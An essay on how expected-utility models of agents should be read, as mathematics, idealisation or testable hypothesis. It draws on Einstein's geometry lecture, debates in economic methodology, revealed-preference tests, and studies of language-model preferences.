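# Expected-Utility Models of Agents: Axioms, Idealisations or Testable Hypotheses?

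## What an expected-utility model says, and the ways to understand it

An expected-utility model is a mathematical description of how an agent chooses when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Each possible outcome of an option has a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The agent in the model chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

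Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* reports that economists still use these models as their main tool in finance and game theory, even though experiments have found many choices that do not fit them. Philosophers mostly treat the same formula as a standard of rational choice, and writers on AI safety have used it to argue about how advanced AI systems will behave. These are not all the same kind of claim, so evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

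### The formula

Take an option A with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome oᵢ if the agent chooses A, and u(oᵢ) its utility. Then:

EU(A) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has something to carry, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry with free hands if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

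If the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same and only the utilities change, to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine the choice. Whoever uses the model also needs some way to establish how far apart the outcomes are.

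Early writers based utilities on money. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, reasoning that an extra coin brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many. This still gives everyone the same utility function. If each person can have their own, Buchak observes in *Decision Theory*, it is not clear that people can find their precise utilities by looking inward. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by starting from an agent's preferences between pairs of options and working back to the utilities.

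### Four axioms and a theorem

The options in their theory are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. An axiom, in this field, is a condition on the agent's preferences between lotteries. The usual modern version of the theory has four axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lays out this version in detail.

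*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, it must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and cannot treat them as incomparable. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this much. But if a preference is just what the agent would pick, the axiom holds almost trivially, because the agent has to pick something.

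*Transitivity* requires that an agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, also likes tea at least as much as milk. The standard defence is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with circular preferences would accept one by one and that would be certain to leave it poorer.

Under the *continuity* axiom, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be death, B be carrying on as before and C be gaining $10. The axiom then implies that some small enough chance of death is worth taking for $10. People tend to object when it is put that way, but they would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

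Under the *independence* axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two options, at the same odds, does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok should also prefer "Cardiff on heads, stay home on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, stay home on tails". The French economist Maurice Allais attacked this axiom in 1953 with a pair of choices that many people make and that violate it. The axiom is not explicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own account. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, credits Jacob Marschak, and Herstein and Milnor, with deriving the formula from axioms in the modern way in the early 1950s.

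The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. Mathematicians call a result of this form a representation theorem because it shows when numbers can represent preferences.

The proof starts by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, the agent finds every outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is defined as the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, swapping each prize in a lottery for its matching gamble doesn't change where the agent ranks the lottery. After all the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain. The proof also assumes that the agent treats a gamble played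 in two stages like a single gamble with the same overall odds. The lottery then amounts to a single gamble whose chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery offers the larger chance.

The choice of 0 and 1 in the argument was arbitrary. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, then Bangkok is 0.75, and if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, leaves the represented preferences unchanged.

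So the theorem leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless, since the ratio depends on where the zero lies. Nor can we compare utilities between two agents, because the same preferences over the three cities fit a traveller who would be delighted to go to Cardiff and one who dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least. The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same under every change of scale. But Mongin notes that economists argued in the 1950s over whether a larger difference means a stronger preference, and mostly concluded that the theorem gives no reason to think so.

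### One choice to measure, another to test

Suppose the prizes are $0, $40 and $100. The observer is free to set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and wants to find u(40). The method is to offer the agent $40 for sure against some chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, and to vary the chance until the agent is indifferent. Say this happens at one half. Then

u(40) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

So far the observer has tested nothing. If the agent had become indifferent at 30% or 70%, the observer would have recorded 0.3 or 0.7, and either value would have fitted the model just as well.

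The agent next chooses between a 45% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $40, again with nothing otherwise. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.45 and the second has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the model predicts that the agent takes the first. If it takes the second instead, no utility function fits both this choice and the earlier one, because this choice would need u(40) to be at least 0.45 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5625, and the earlier one fixed it at 0.5. A small measurement error would not change the prediction, since an observer who had measured u(40) as 0.55 would still have expected the agent to take the first gamble.

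The prediction also follows from the axioms with no mention of utility. The agent is indifferent between $40 and a coin toss for $100. By independence, it is also indifferent between an 80% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of that coin toss, which amounts to a 40% chance of $100. It therefore prefers a 45% chance of $100 to an 80% chance of $40.

The observer also assumes that the agent understood the odds, believed the offers and kept the same tastes from one question to the next. Philosophers of science call these auxiliary assumptions. Mongin counts the subject's understanding of probability, and the subject's consistency from one set of answers to another, among the crucial ones in real experiments. A prediction may fail because one of these assumptions is false.

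### Savage: probabilities from preferences too

The odds in the example were given. In most decisions they are not, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover such cases. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette or no omelette, while using the saucer protects the other five eggs but leaves the saucer to wash. Savage defines an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the set-up includes no probabilities.

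The probabilities come from the agent's preferences. Suppose someone can bet on heads or on tails for the same prize, which is worth the same to them either way. If they prefer to bet on heads, they think heads is more likely. Savage built this idea into six axioms. One of them, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of the independence axiom. It says that an agent comparing two acts ignores any state in which both have the same consequence. Savage proved from the axioms that the agent's preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function in which only the zero and unit are arbitrary. Frank Ramsey had proposed something close to this in 1926 but never gave a full proof.

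Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of an act that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

Savage's version is more realistic for an observer than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it is harder to apply because the observer has to infer both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. An agent that turns down a coin toss for $100 may not care much about $100, or it may suspect the coin is biased. Separating these explanations takes many more choices than von Neumann and Morgenstern's version requires, since there the observer already knows the odds and has to infer only the utilities.

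### Uses and readings

Buchak distinguishes three uses of expected-utility theory. The first is to describe behaviour, as when an economist predicts how much insurance people will buy. The second is to prescribe it, as when an adviser points out that two of a client's choices cannot both serve the same ends. The third is to interpret it, by inferring what someone believes and wants from what they do. Ramsey inferred beliefs from choices in this way. The philosopher Donald Davidson later argued that the inference works only if the interpreter assumes that the other person's attitudes are rationally coherent.

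Savage mainly used his postulates to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to catch contradictions in one's beliefs. If he found himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, and on reflection he changed at least one of the three preferences. He called the postulates a "crude and shallow empirical theory" of how people behave, though useful within limits. A theory can guide decisions even if it describes people badly. As Moscati remarks, someone may agree that buying a lottery ticket is not sensible and still buy one.

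Philosophers also disagree about what the model's utilities and probabilities refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) separates a modest claim, that people choose *as if* they had such utilities and probabilities, from a bolder one, that they really have degrees of belief and desire that produce their choices in this way. The theorems cannot settle which is right, because they show only that certain preferences can be represented by an expected-utility formula, and Thoma notes that the same preferences may admit other representations. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours treating utilities as psychologically real when the aim is to describe, and as mere summaries of preference when the aim is to prescribe. If utilities are mere summaries, an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities at all.

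The claim that an agent fits the model can be read in at least four ways. These readings differ most clearly when the agent's choice conflicts with the model, so suppose that the agent from the example takes the 80% chance of $40 after all.

Read as mathematics, the model is a theorem about any preferences that satisfy the axioms, and a choice that does not fit the model shows only that this agent's preferences do not satisfy them. Read as an idealisation, the model is a simplification that its users know to be false, like a frictionless plane in physics, and they will ask whether the misfit is large enough to matter for their purpose. Others hold that an observer must assume rough agreement with the model before behaviour can count as evidence of beliefs and goals at all. They will first suspect that they have misread the agent, which perhaps did not believe the stated odds or cared about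 something besides money. Finally, the model may be a refutable hypothesis about what the agent will choose, in which case the choice counts against it to the extent that the auxiliary assumptions are well supported.

Which reading is meant matters less with people, because there are many other ways to find out what a person wants. Goals are harder to identify in learned systems, AI systems whose behaviour comes from training. When programmers write a planning program by hand, they specify the quantity it should maximise, and anyone can read it in the code. Nobody writes down the goals of a learned system. Its developers choose what the training rewards, but the trained system may pursue something else, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Anyone who attributes a utility function to such a system has to infer it from the system's choices, or from its answers to questions about what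 it would choose, using some version of the procedure with the $40. If two of those choices conflict, one observer will conclude that the system has no stable goals and another that the questions were badly put. Forecasting that a more capable successor will pursue some goal consistently also requires the model to be at least approximately true of that successor, which no theorem can establish.

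## The comparison with geometry

Geometry raised a similar difficulty long before decision theory did. Euclid's theorems follow with certainty from his axioms, and for about two thousand years most people also took them to be true of the space around them. In *Geometry and Experience* (1921), a lecture given to the Prussian Academy of Sciences that January, Albert Einstein explained how the theorems can follow from the axioms without being true of physical space.

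### Two things called geometry

Einstein asks why mathematics fits real objects so well when it is a product of thought and doesn't depend on observation. He answers that the propositions of mathematics are never both certain and about real objects: "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality".

He illustrates this with the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. On the older view, everyone knows what points and straight lines are and can therefore see that the axiom is true. By Einstein's time, mathematicians had come to take "point" and "straight line" to stand for any objects that satisfy the axioms, which therefore serve as definitions. Einstein calls such axioms "implicit definitions", a term he borrows from the philosopher Moritz Schlick.

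Such axioms settle little about real things, as a globe shows. If "point" means a place on the globe and "straight line" means a great circle, such as the equator or a circle through both poles, then the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points is false, because infinitely many great circles pass through the two poles. If "straight line" instead means the path of a tunnel bored directly from one place to another, the axiom is true, because only one such path joins any two places. The globe is the same in both cases, and neither result affects Euclid's theorems as mathematics.

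Einstein turns the axioms into a claim about the world by adding the statement that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's geometry allows for bodies in three dimensions. He calls the result "practical geometry" and counts it as the oldest branch of physics. Practical geometry can be wrong, because measurement might show that solid bodies behave differently.

He credits this view with making general relativity possible. Suppose someone lays short measuring rods around the rim of a spinning disc and across its diameter. According to special relativity, a moving rod contracts along its direction of motion. The rods on the rim therefore shorten and those along the diameter do not, so more rods fit around the rim and the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter. If geometry describes how measuring rods behave, Euclid's geometry is false on the disc.

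### Poincaré's way of keeping Euclid

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had argued that no measurement could force this conclusion on anyone. Real rods expand with heat and bend under forces, so a geometry G makes predictions only when combined with physical laws P that describe how rods behave, and measurements can test only the two together. If surveyors find a triangle whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees, they can keep Euclid's geometry by deciding that the light bent between the corners. Poincaré expected physicists always to do this, because Euclid's geometry is the simplest.

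Einstein concedes that Poincaré is right in the long run. In a complete physics, the behaviour of rods and clocks would follow from a theory of atoms, and then geometry and physics could only be tested together. Physicists in 1921 had no such theory and had to take rods and clocks as given.

He also thinks the imperfection of real rods matters less than it seems, because a physicist can determine a rod's condition, including its temperature, accurately enough to leave little doubt about how it will compare with other rods. Practical geometry rests on a principle that experience can check, namely that two lengths found equal once are equal always and everywhere. The same should then hold for clocks, and the evidence is that atoms of one element emit light at sharply defined frequencies, which they would not do if their rates depended on where they had been.

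None of this refutes Poincaré, but it makes his way of keeping Euclidean geometry look less attractive. To keep it on the spinning disc or near the sun, we have to assume that some influence distorts every kind of rod and light ray by the same amount. If the only evidence for that influence is the measurements it was introduced to explain, it doesn't explain them.

### From rods to preferences

The representation theorem belongs with pure geometry. It is certain because "lottery" and "prefers" can stand for anything that satisfies the four axioms, even if no agent is involved. Liquids whose volumes add exactly when mixed are one example, if a lottery is a mixture in stated proportions and "preferred to" means "denser than". Any two mixtures can be ranked, the ranking is transitive, and adding the same amount of a third liquid to equal volumes of two others does not change which is denser.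 All four axioms hold, and the "utility" of a liquid is its density. Alcohol and water shrink slightly when mixed, so for them the model is an approximation.

A claim about a person or a program needs linking assumptions, which tie the formal terms to something observable. In the example with $40 and $100, an option was a gamble as the observer described it, an outcome was the amount of money the agent received, and the agent preferred whatever it picked. Each of these assumptions could have been different. An outcome might be the agent's total wealth, or the money together with the regret at missing a larger prize. An agent might also pick an option it does not prefer by mistake. The theorem does not determine which of these assumptions to use, just as Euclid's axioms do not determine whether a straight line is a tunnel or a great circle.

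Decision theorists also need a counterpart to Einstein's principle about lengths, which is that an agent that prefers one thing to another today still does so in the next test. This can fail in animals. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) offered starlings a choice between food sources and then added an inferior one as a decoy. A rational chooser should ignore the decoy, but it affected the birds' choices. Birds can't be told about their options as people can, so they have to learn by repeated exposure, which can change their physiological state, for example by making them hungrier. Schuck-Paim and colleagues varied the birds' state and found that the apparent irrationality appeared and disappeared with such differences. This is closer to a physicist checking the temperature of a rod than to Poincaré's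 way of keeping a theory, which would have been merely to blame hunger after the fact.

### One pair of answers, a pass or a failure

The choice of linking assumption can determine the whole result for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in words. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 such models with pairs of outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only a one-letter reply. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" both before and after the two outcomes were swapped.

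If each answer expresses a preference, GPT-4o prefers the money to the car and the car to the money. On this interpretation, GPT-4o does not fit the expected-utility model, because each outcome would need a higher utility than the other.

Suppose instead that a preference is the share of answers each outcome receives across both orders. GPT-4o picked the money half the time and the car half the time, so it counts as indifferent. Two equal utilities represent this indifference, so GPT-4o passes. Mazeika and colleagues use this second rule.

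(An observer could also treat the letters themselves as the options. GPT-4o would then have a perfectly consistent preference for answering "A", and no known opinion about cars.)

The stricter rule is also useful. *LCES* (2025), a method for grading student essays by having language models compare them in pairs, counts a verdict as inconsistent if it changes with the order of the essays. On one set of essays, 51.4% of the small model Mistral-7B's verdicts were inconsistent. The averaging rule would treat these as indifference and find no contradictions. The stricter rule suits grading better because essays have human grades that the model is supposed to match, whereas nobody has marked a right answer for the choice between $3,000 and a car.

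However, evidence can help us choose between the two rules, because indifference between two options has implications for choices between others. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should choose $4,000 over the car and the car over $2,000, whichever option is listed first. If it keeps answering "A" whatever the sum, the averaging rule implies that it is indifferent between the car and both $2,000 and $4,000, and therefore between $2,000 and $4,000. Asking directly whether it prefers $4,000 to $2,000 would expose the contradiction. So a rule that could fit any answers about one pair can fail when we ask about several.

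*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It estimates the effect of an option's position separately from the effect of its utility, and finds that position mattered mainly when the two options were close in utility. This is roughly what we would expect if the language models used position to break near-ties, so it makes the indifference reading more believable. The support is not fully independent, because the same statistical model estimates both the effect of position and which options are close in utility.

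### Is microeconomics a branch of mathematics?

Economists had compared their subject with geometry long before this. A post on the blog EconoSpeak, *sciod 12 euclidean rhapsodies* (2014), traces the comparison to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that economists could build either a pure science like mathematics or a realistic one like experimental physics. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argued in 1983 that they had built a pure science and mistaken it for a realistic one. Schabas (1986), in *An Assessment of the Scientific Standing of Economics*, summarises the charge that economics resembles Euclidean geometry, which people wrongly regarded as the science of space until general relativity.

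Rosenberg's main evidence, in *Economics--Mathematical Politics or Science of Diminishing Returns?* (1994, first published in 1992), is that economists forecast particular events no better than in Adam Smith's day. He holds that a science must learn from its failed predictions to make better ones. According to Hands (2001), in *Reflection without Rules*, Rosenberg blames the lack of improvement on the fact that economists explain actions by beliefs and desires. Rosenberg thinks these do not match the kinds of thing that nature is divided into, so explanations that use them cannot get much more accurate. On this view, economists can only work out the consequences of an abstract definition of rationality, which is applied mathematics. Rosenberg also suggested that economic theory is a part of political philosophy, concerned with which institutions people would agree to.

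In an early reply, *What Economics is Not*, the economist D. Wade Hands (1984) argued that Rosenberg had shown neither that economics fails to be a science nor that it is merely mathematics. These claims need separate arguments, because a field such as astrology can predict badly without being mathematics. In the 2001 book, Hands adds that much of economics deals with whole markets and with statistics, where Rosenberg's complaint about beliefs and desires has less force, and that the record of prediction may look better if one counts the work of applied economists. In *Economics*, a review of Rosenberg's book, Colander (1994) agrees with much of the verdict on high theory but thinks most economists are closer to engineers, who care whether a theory works when they apply it.

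Schabas objects that Rosenberg has described the habits of economists, whose theory may still have empirical content even if they are reluctant to give it up. She thinks Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy is a better comparison, because it survived a great deal of contrary evidence but was always an empirical theory about the planets.

Einstein's distinction suggests that Rosenberg and the critics are each right about some uses of the theory. An economist who proves theorems about agents that satisfy the axioms, without specifying what would count as such an agent, is doing mathematics, while one who uses the same axioms to predict how people will choose between gambles is making a claim about people. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, reports that experiments have refuted many fundamental claims of mainstream economics, which would be impossible if those claims were only theorems.

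### Principles that need no experiment

Some economists would have rejected both descriptions. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that economics starts from the proposition that human beings act, meaning that they choose goals and look for means to reach them. He thought this was certain without any evidence, since anyone who tries to refute it is acting with a purpose. In his view, the rest of economic theory follows by deduction, so experiments have nothing to test. Hands quotes Mises denying that this makes economics like mathematics, because its starting point is self-evident and not an arbitrary axiom. Einstein had called the view of axioms as self-evident the older one.

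Lionel Robbins, writing in London in the 1930s, was less extreme. He thought the basic postulates of economics came from everyday experience and that "they have only to be stated to be recognized as obvious". Dupré (1993), in *Could There Be a Science of Economics?*, quotes this remark and replies that the postulates are plainly false. Hardly anyone has a settled ranking of a dining table against two weeks in Crete, or of an elephant against three camels.

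In 1938, Terence Hutchison objected that we can get certainty of this kind only by giving up content. If no conceivable observation would count against a proposition, we cannot learn from it which possible events will happen. Hutchison was especially suspicious of the phrase "other things being equal" when economists did not specify which things, because they could then blame any failure on something that had not been equal.

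The history of geometry is also awkward for Mises. Hands traces Mises's approach to Immanuel Kant, whose account of space took the truth of Euclid's axioms for granted. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge*, first published in German in 1920, Reichenbach (1965) concluded that either relativity was false or parts of Kant's philosophy had to change. The economist John Quiggin uses the same history to criticise the Austrian school in his post *Austrian economics and Flat Earth geography* (2014). A follower of Mises could answer, perhaps rightly, that purposeful action is a safer starting point than Euclid's axioms were. But someone who breaks the independence axiom in Allais's pair of choices is still acting with a purpose, so the certainty of "human beings act", if it has any, does not extend to the expected-utility formula.

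### What would play the part of the rival geometry?

It took more than one bad measurement for physicists to give up Euclid's geometry. Mathematicians worked out other geometries in the nineteenth century, but physicists kept using Euclid's. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century on later figures. Some of them kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which was reasonable because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune, but nobody found the planet. General relativity, which combined Bernhard Riemann's geometry with a new theory of gravity, gave the right orbit without an extra planet. It also predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, and observers of the 1919 eclipse found the bending.

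The winning theory was a package of geometry and physics, as Poincaré would have expected. It also explained why Euclid's geometry had worked so well, because Riemann's geometry approaches Euclid's as the region gets smaller. A rival to expected utility should meet similar standards. It should be more accurate than expected utility at predicting choices that weren't used to fit it, and it should agree with expected utility where that already works.

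Schabas notes that Rosenberg saw nothing outside economics that could be used to choose between economic theories, as physics was used to choose between geometries. She suggested that psychology might one day be used this way. For human choices, psychologists and economists have since developed several serious candidates.

For language models, a candidate appeared in September 2026. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) supposes that a model has several rankings and draws one at random each time it answers. Each ranking can be consistent even when the answers as a whole form a cycle. For example, if a model has three equally likely rankings, which from best to worst are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two-thirds.

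Researchers asked seven models to compare every pair of items in sets of 50, with several wordings and in both orders. The tasks included judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did. In the car task, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

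The evidence against a single ranking is a little weaker than it looks. Chawla and colleagues tested for a pattern that must hold if the answers come from one ranking plus random noise of the same kind for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, which means a single ranking can break the pattern. But if the noise in each item is independent, a single ranking still cannot produce a circle like the one in the car task, except by an accident of sampling.

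Even if the mixture keeps doing better, it replaces less of the old theory than Riemann's geometry did, because each ranking in the mixture still has its own utility function. The choices also involved no gambles, so they do not test whether a model weighs utilities by probabilities.

The comparison is also limited because physicists were asking about one space, whereas here a rival model may fit some agents better but not others, and the answer can change even with the task. Chawla and colleagues estimate that Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

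Expected-utility theory also differs from geometry in that a person who doesn't fit the axioms may have made a mistake. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes mocked the economists of his day by comparing them to Euclidean geometers in a non-Euclidean world, who see apparently parallel lines meet and scold them for not keeping straight. The scolding is absurd because if a rod doesn't fit Euclid's geometry, only the description of the rod can be corrected. But it may make sense to correct an agent. When Savage noticed circular preferences in himself, he changed one of them and kept the axioms. An observer therefore can't tell from a failed prediction alone whether to correct the person or the description.

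## What a finite set of choices can refute

We need to ask whether to correct the agent or the description only after a choice has conflicted with the model, and some claims about an agent never conflict with any choice. An observer sees a finite number of choices, while the axioms cover every possible pair of lotteries. Suppose the observer has settled the linking assumptions, so that it is clear what the options are and the agent never picks one option when it prefers another on offer. Economists have worked out exactly which finite records of choices then conflict with the theory, and some of the axioms rule out nothing that anyone could observe.

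### Purchases that no utility function fits

Much of this work concerns shopping, where an agent with some money faces a set of prices and buys what it likes. An observer learns more from a purchase than from a choice between two options, because the agent has turned down everything else it could have afforded.

Suppose there are two goods. On Monday the first costs 2 and the second costs 1, and the agent buys four units of the first and two of the second, written (4, 2). On Tuesday the prices are reversed and the agent buys (2, 4). The agent spends 10 each day. But on Monday (2, 4) would have cost only 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, and on Tuesday (4, 2) would have cost only 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

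No utility function that increases with the quantity of each good fits both purchases. On Monday the agent could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on another unit of the first good, making (3, 4). It bought (4, 2) instead, so (4, 2) must be at least as good as (3, 4) and therefore better than (2, 4). On Tuesday it bought (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 3), so by the same reasoning (2, 4) must be better than (4, 2).

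The argument depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, an agent that picks one option might have been just as happy with the other, so any set of choices is consistent with complete indifference.

Economists call a bundle *revealed preferred* to another if the agent bought it when it could have afforded the other, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other would have cost less. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids circles in which a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B but B is strictly revealed preferred to A. The Monday and Tuesday purchases form a circle of two. A longer circle need not contain a shorter one, so comparing purchases two at a time can miss a violation.

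In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for such a record. In the version given by Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, a record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it, leaving aside functions that allow the agent to reach a point where nothing nearby would be better. Both conditions hold exactly when we can find two numbers for each purchase t, a utility uₜ and a positive λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

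uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent on t).

λₜ is roughly the utility one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. For the two days in the example, the inequalities are u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −2λ(Monday) and u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −2λ(Tuesday). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Any solution to the inequalities directly provides a utility function. Each purchase t gives any bundle a provisional score of uₜ plus λₜ times the difference between the bundle's cost at the prices of t and the amount spent at t. The bundle's utility is the lowest of these scores. A function built this way is always concave, which means roughly that extra units never bring more utility than earlier ones did. So if any utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too, and no purchases of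 this kind can refute concavity separately. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) identify further settings in which a liking for mixtures, a property closely related to concavity, adds nothing testable. They also provide a test for the settings in which it has testable implications.

### How far a record is from consistent

A record of a thousand purchases can fail GARP because of one slip. Afriat therefore proposed the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, which measures how serious the failure is. For a given number e between 0 and 1, one bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, which breaks the circles of revealed preference that violate GARP. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains.

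In the example, each rejected bundle would have cost 8 out of a budget of 10. At e = 0.9 the reduced budget is 9, so each rejected bundle is still affordable with money left over, and the circle remains. At e = 0.8 the reduced budget is exactly 8, so neither comparison is strict and the violation disappears. The violation returns for any higher e, so the index is 0.8.

Many economists take this to mean that the agent wasted 20% of its money. That makes sense if the agent likes the two bundles equally, because it then paid 10 each day for something it could have had for 8. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) questions this reading and argues that the index can disagree with other plausible measures of irrationality. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of how far an agent is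 from reaching its level of utility at the lowest cost. The defence is reasonable for an agent that has a utility function but shops carelessly. If the agent has no stable preferences, it is hard to say what it should have bought with the money.

Another measure of the failure is how much a trader could gain from it, as in a money pump. A trader who could buy each bundle on the day it cost 8 and sell it to the agent on the day the agent paid 10 would make 4 on sales of 20. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes training language models to satisfy conditions such as GARP, compares money-pump measures with the efficiency index. Money-pump measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in what the agent buys can make them jump. The efficiency index changes smoothly but can equal 1 for a record that violates GARP, if one of the rejected bundles would have cost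 exactly what the agent spent.

### From utility to expected utility

None of this yet involves probability. To bring it in, economists let the "goods" be payments that depend on what happens. Imagine one ticket that pays $1 if it rains on a certain day and another that pays $1 if it stays dry. An experimenter makes the agent two offers, only one of which will be carried out:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | The agent buys | Total cost | Cost of the reverse |
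|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 40 cents | 20 cents | 2 rain, 1 dry | $1.00 | 1 rain, 2 dry: $0.80 |
| Second offer | 20 cents | 40 cents | 4 rain, 8 dry | $4.00 | 8 rain, 4 dry: $3.20 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the second purchase would have cost $3.20 at the first prices and the agent had only $1 to spend. But no expected-utility model fits them. In the first offer the agent paid extra to receive the larger sum in the rain, which makes sense only if it thinks rain is more likely than dry weather. In the second it paid extra to receive the larger sum in dry weather, so it must think dry weather is more likely. Echenique credits this style of argument to Larry Epstein, who used it in 2000 to test whether an agent's choices are guided by any fixed probabilities.

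The refutation still depends on the linking assumption that an outcome is just an amount of money. An agent that badly needs its first two dollars if it rains, and has better uses for larger sums if it stays dry, could have made both purchases. We could then describe it as maximising a utility that depends on both the weather and the money.

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the complete test for subjective expected utility, the usual name for Savage's version of the theory. Their test assumes that the agent is risk-averse, meaning that its utility for money is concave. It starts from a list of pairs of payoffs taken from the record, where the first payoff in each pair is larger than the second. The two may come from different purchases and different states of the world. The list must be balanced, so that each state appears among the larger payoffs as often as among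 the smaller ones, and so does each purchase. If pᵢ is the price the agent faced for the larger payoff in pair i, and qᵢ the price for the smaller one, then every balanced list must satisfy

(p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (pₙ ÷ qₙ) ≤ 1.

Under this condition, the agent must not, on balance, take larger payoffs where they cost more. The ticket purchases violate it. The first offer gives the pair $2 in rain and $1 if dry, and the second gives $8 if dry and $4 in rain. The list is balanced because rain, dry weather and each of the two purchases appear once among the larger payoffs and once among the smaller ones. The product of the price ratios is (40 ÷ 20) × (40 ÷ 20) = 4.

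The condition follows from how an expected-utility maximiser buys tickets. For each state, it buys until the state's probability times the utility of one more dollar in that state equals the ticket's price times λ, the value to the agent of extra money in that purchase. Each price ratio in the product therefore contains a ratio of probabilities, a ratio of λs and a ratio of marginal utilities. Because the list is balanced, multiplying the price ratios cancels all the probabilities and λs. This leaves the marginal utility of each larger payoff divided by that of the smaller one, which is never more than 1 for a risk-averse agent.

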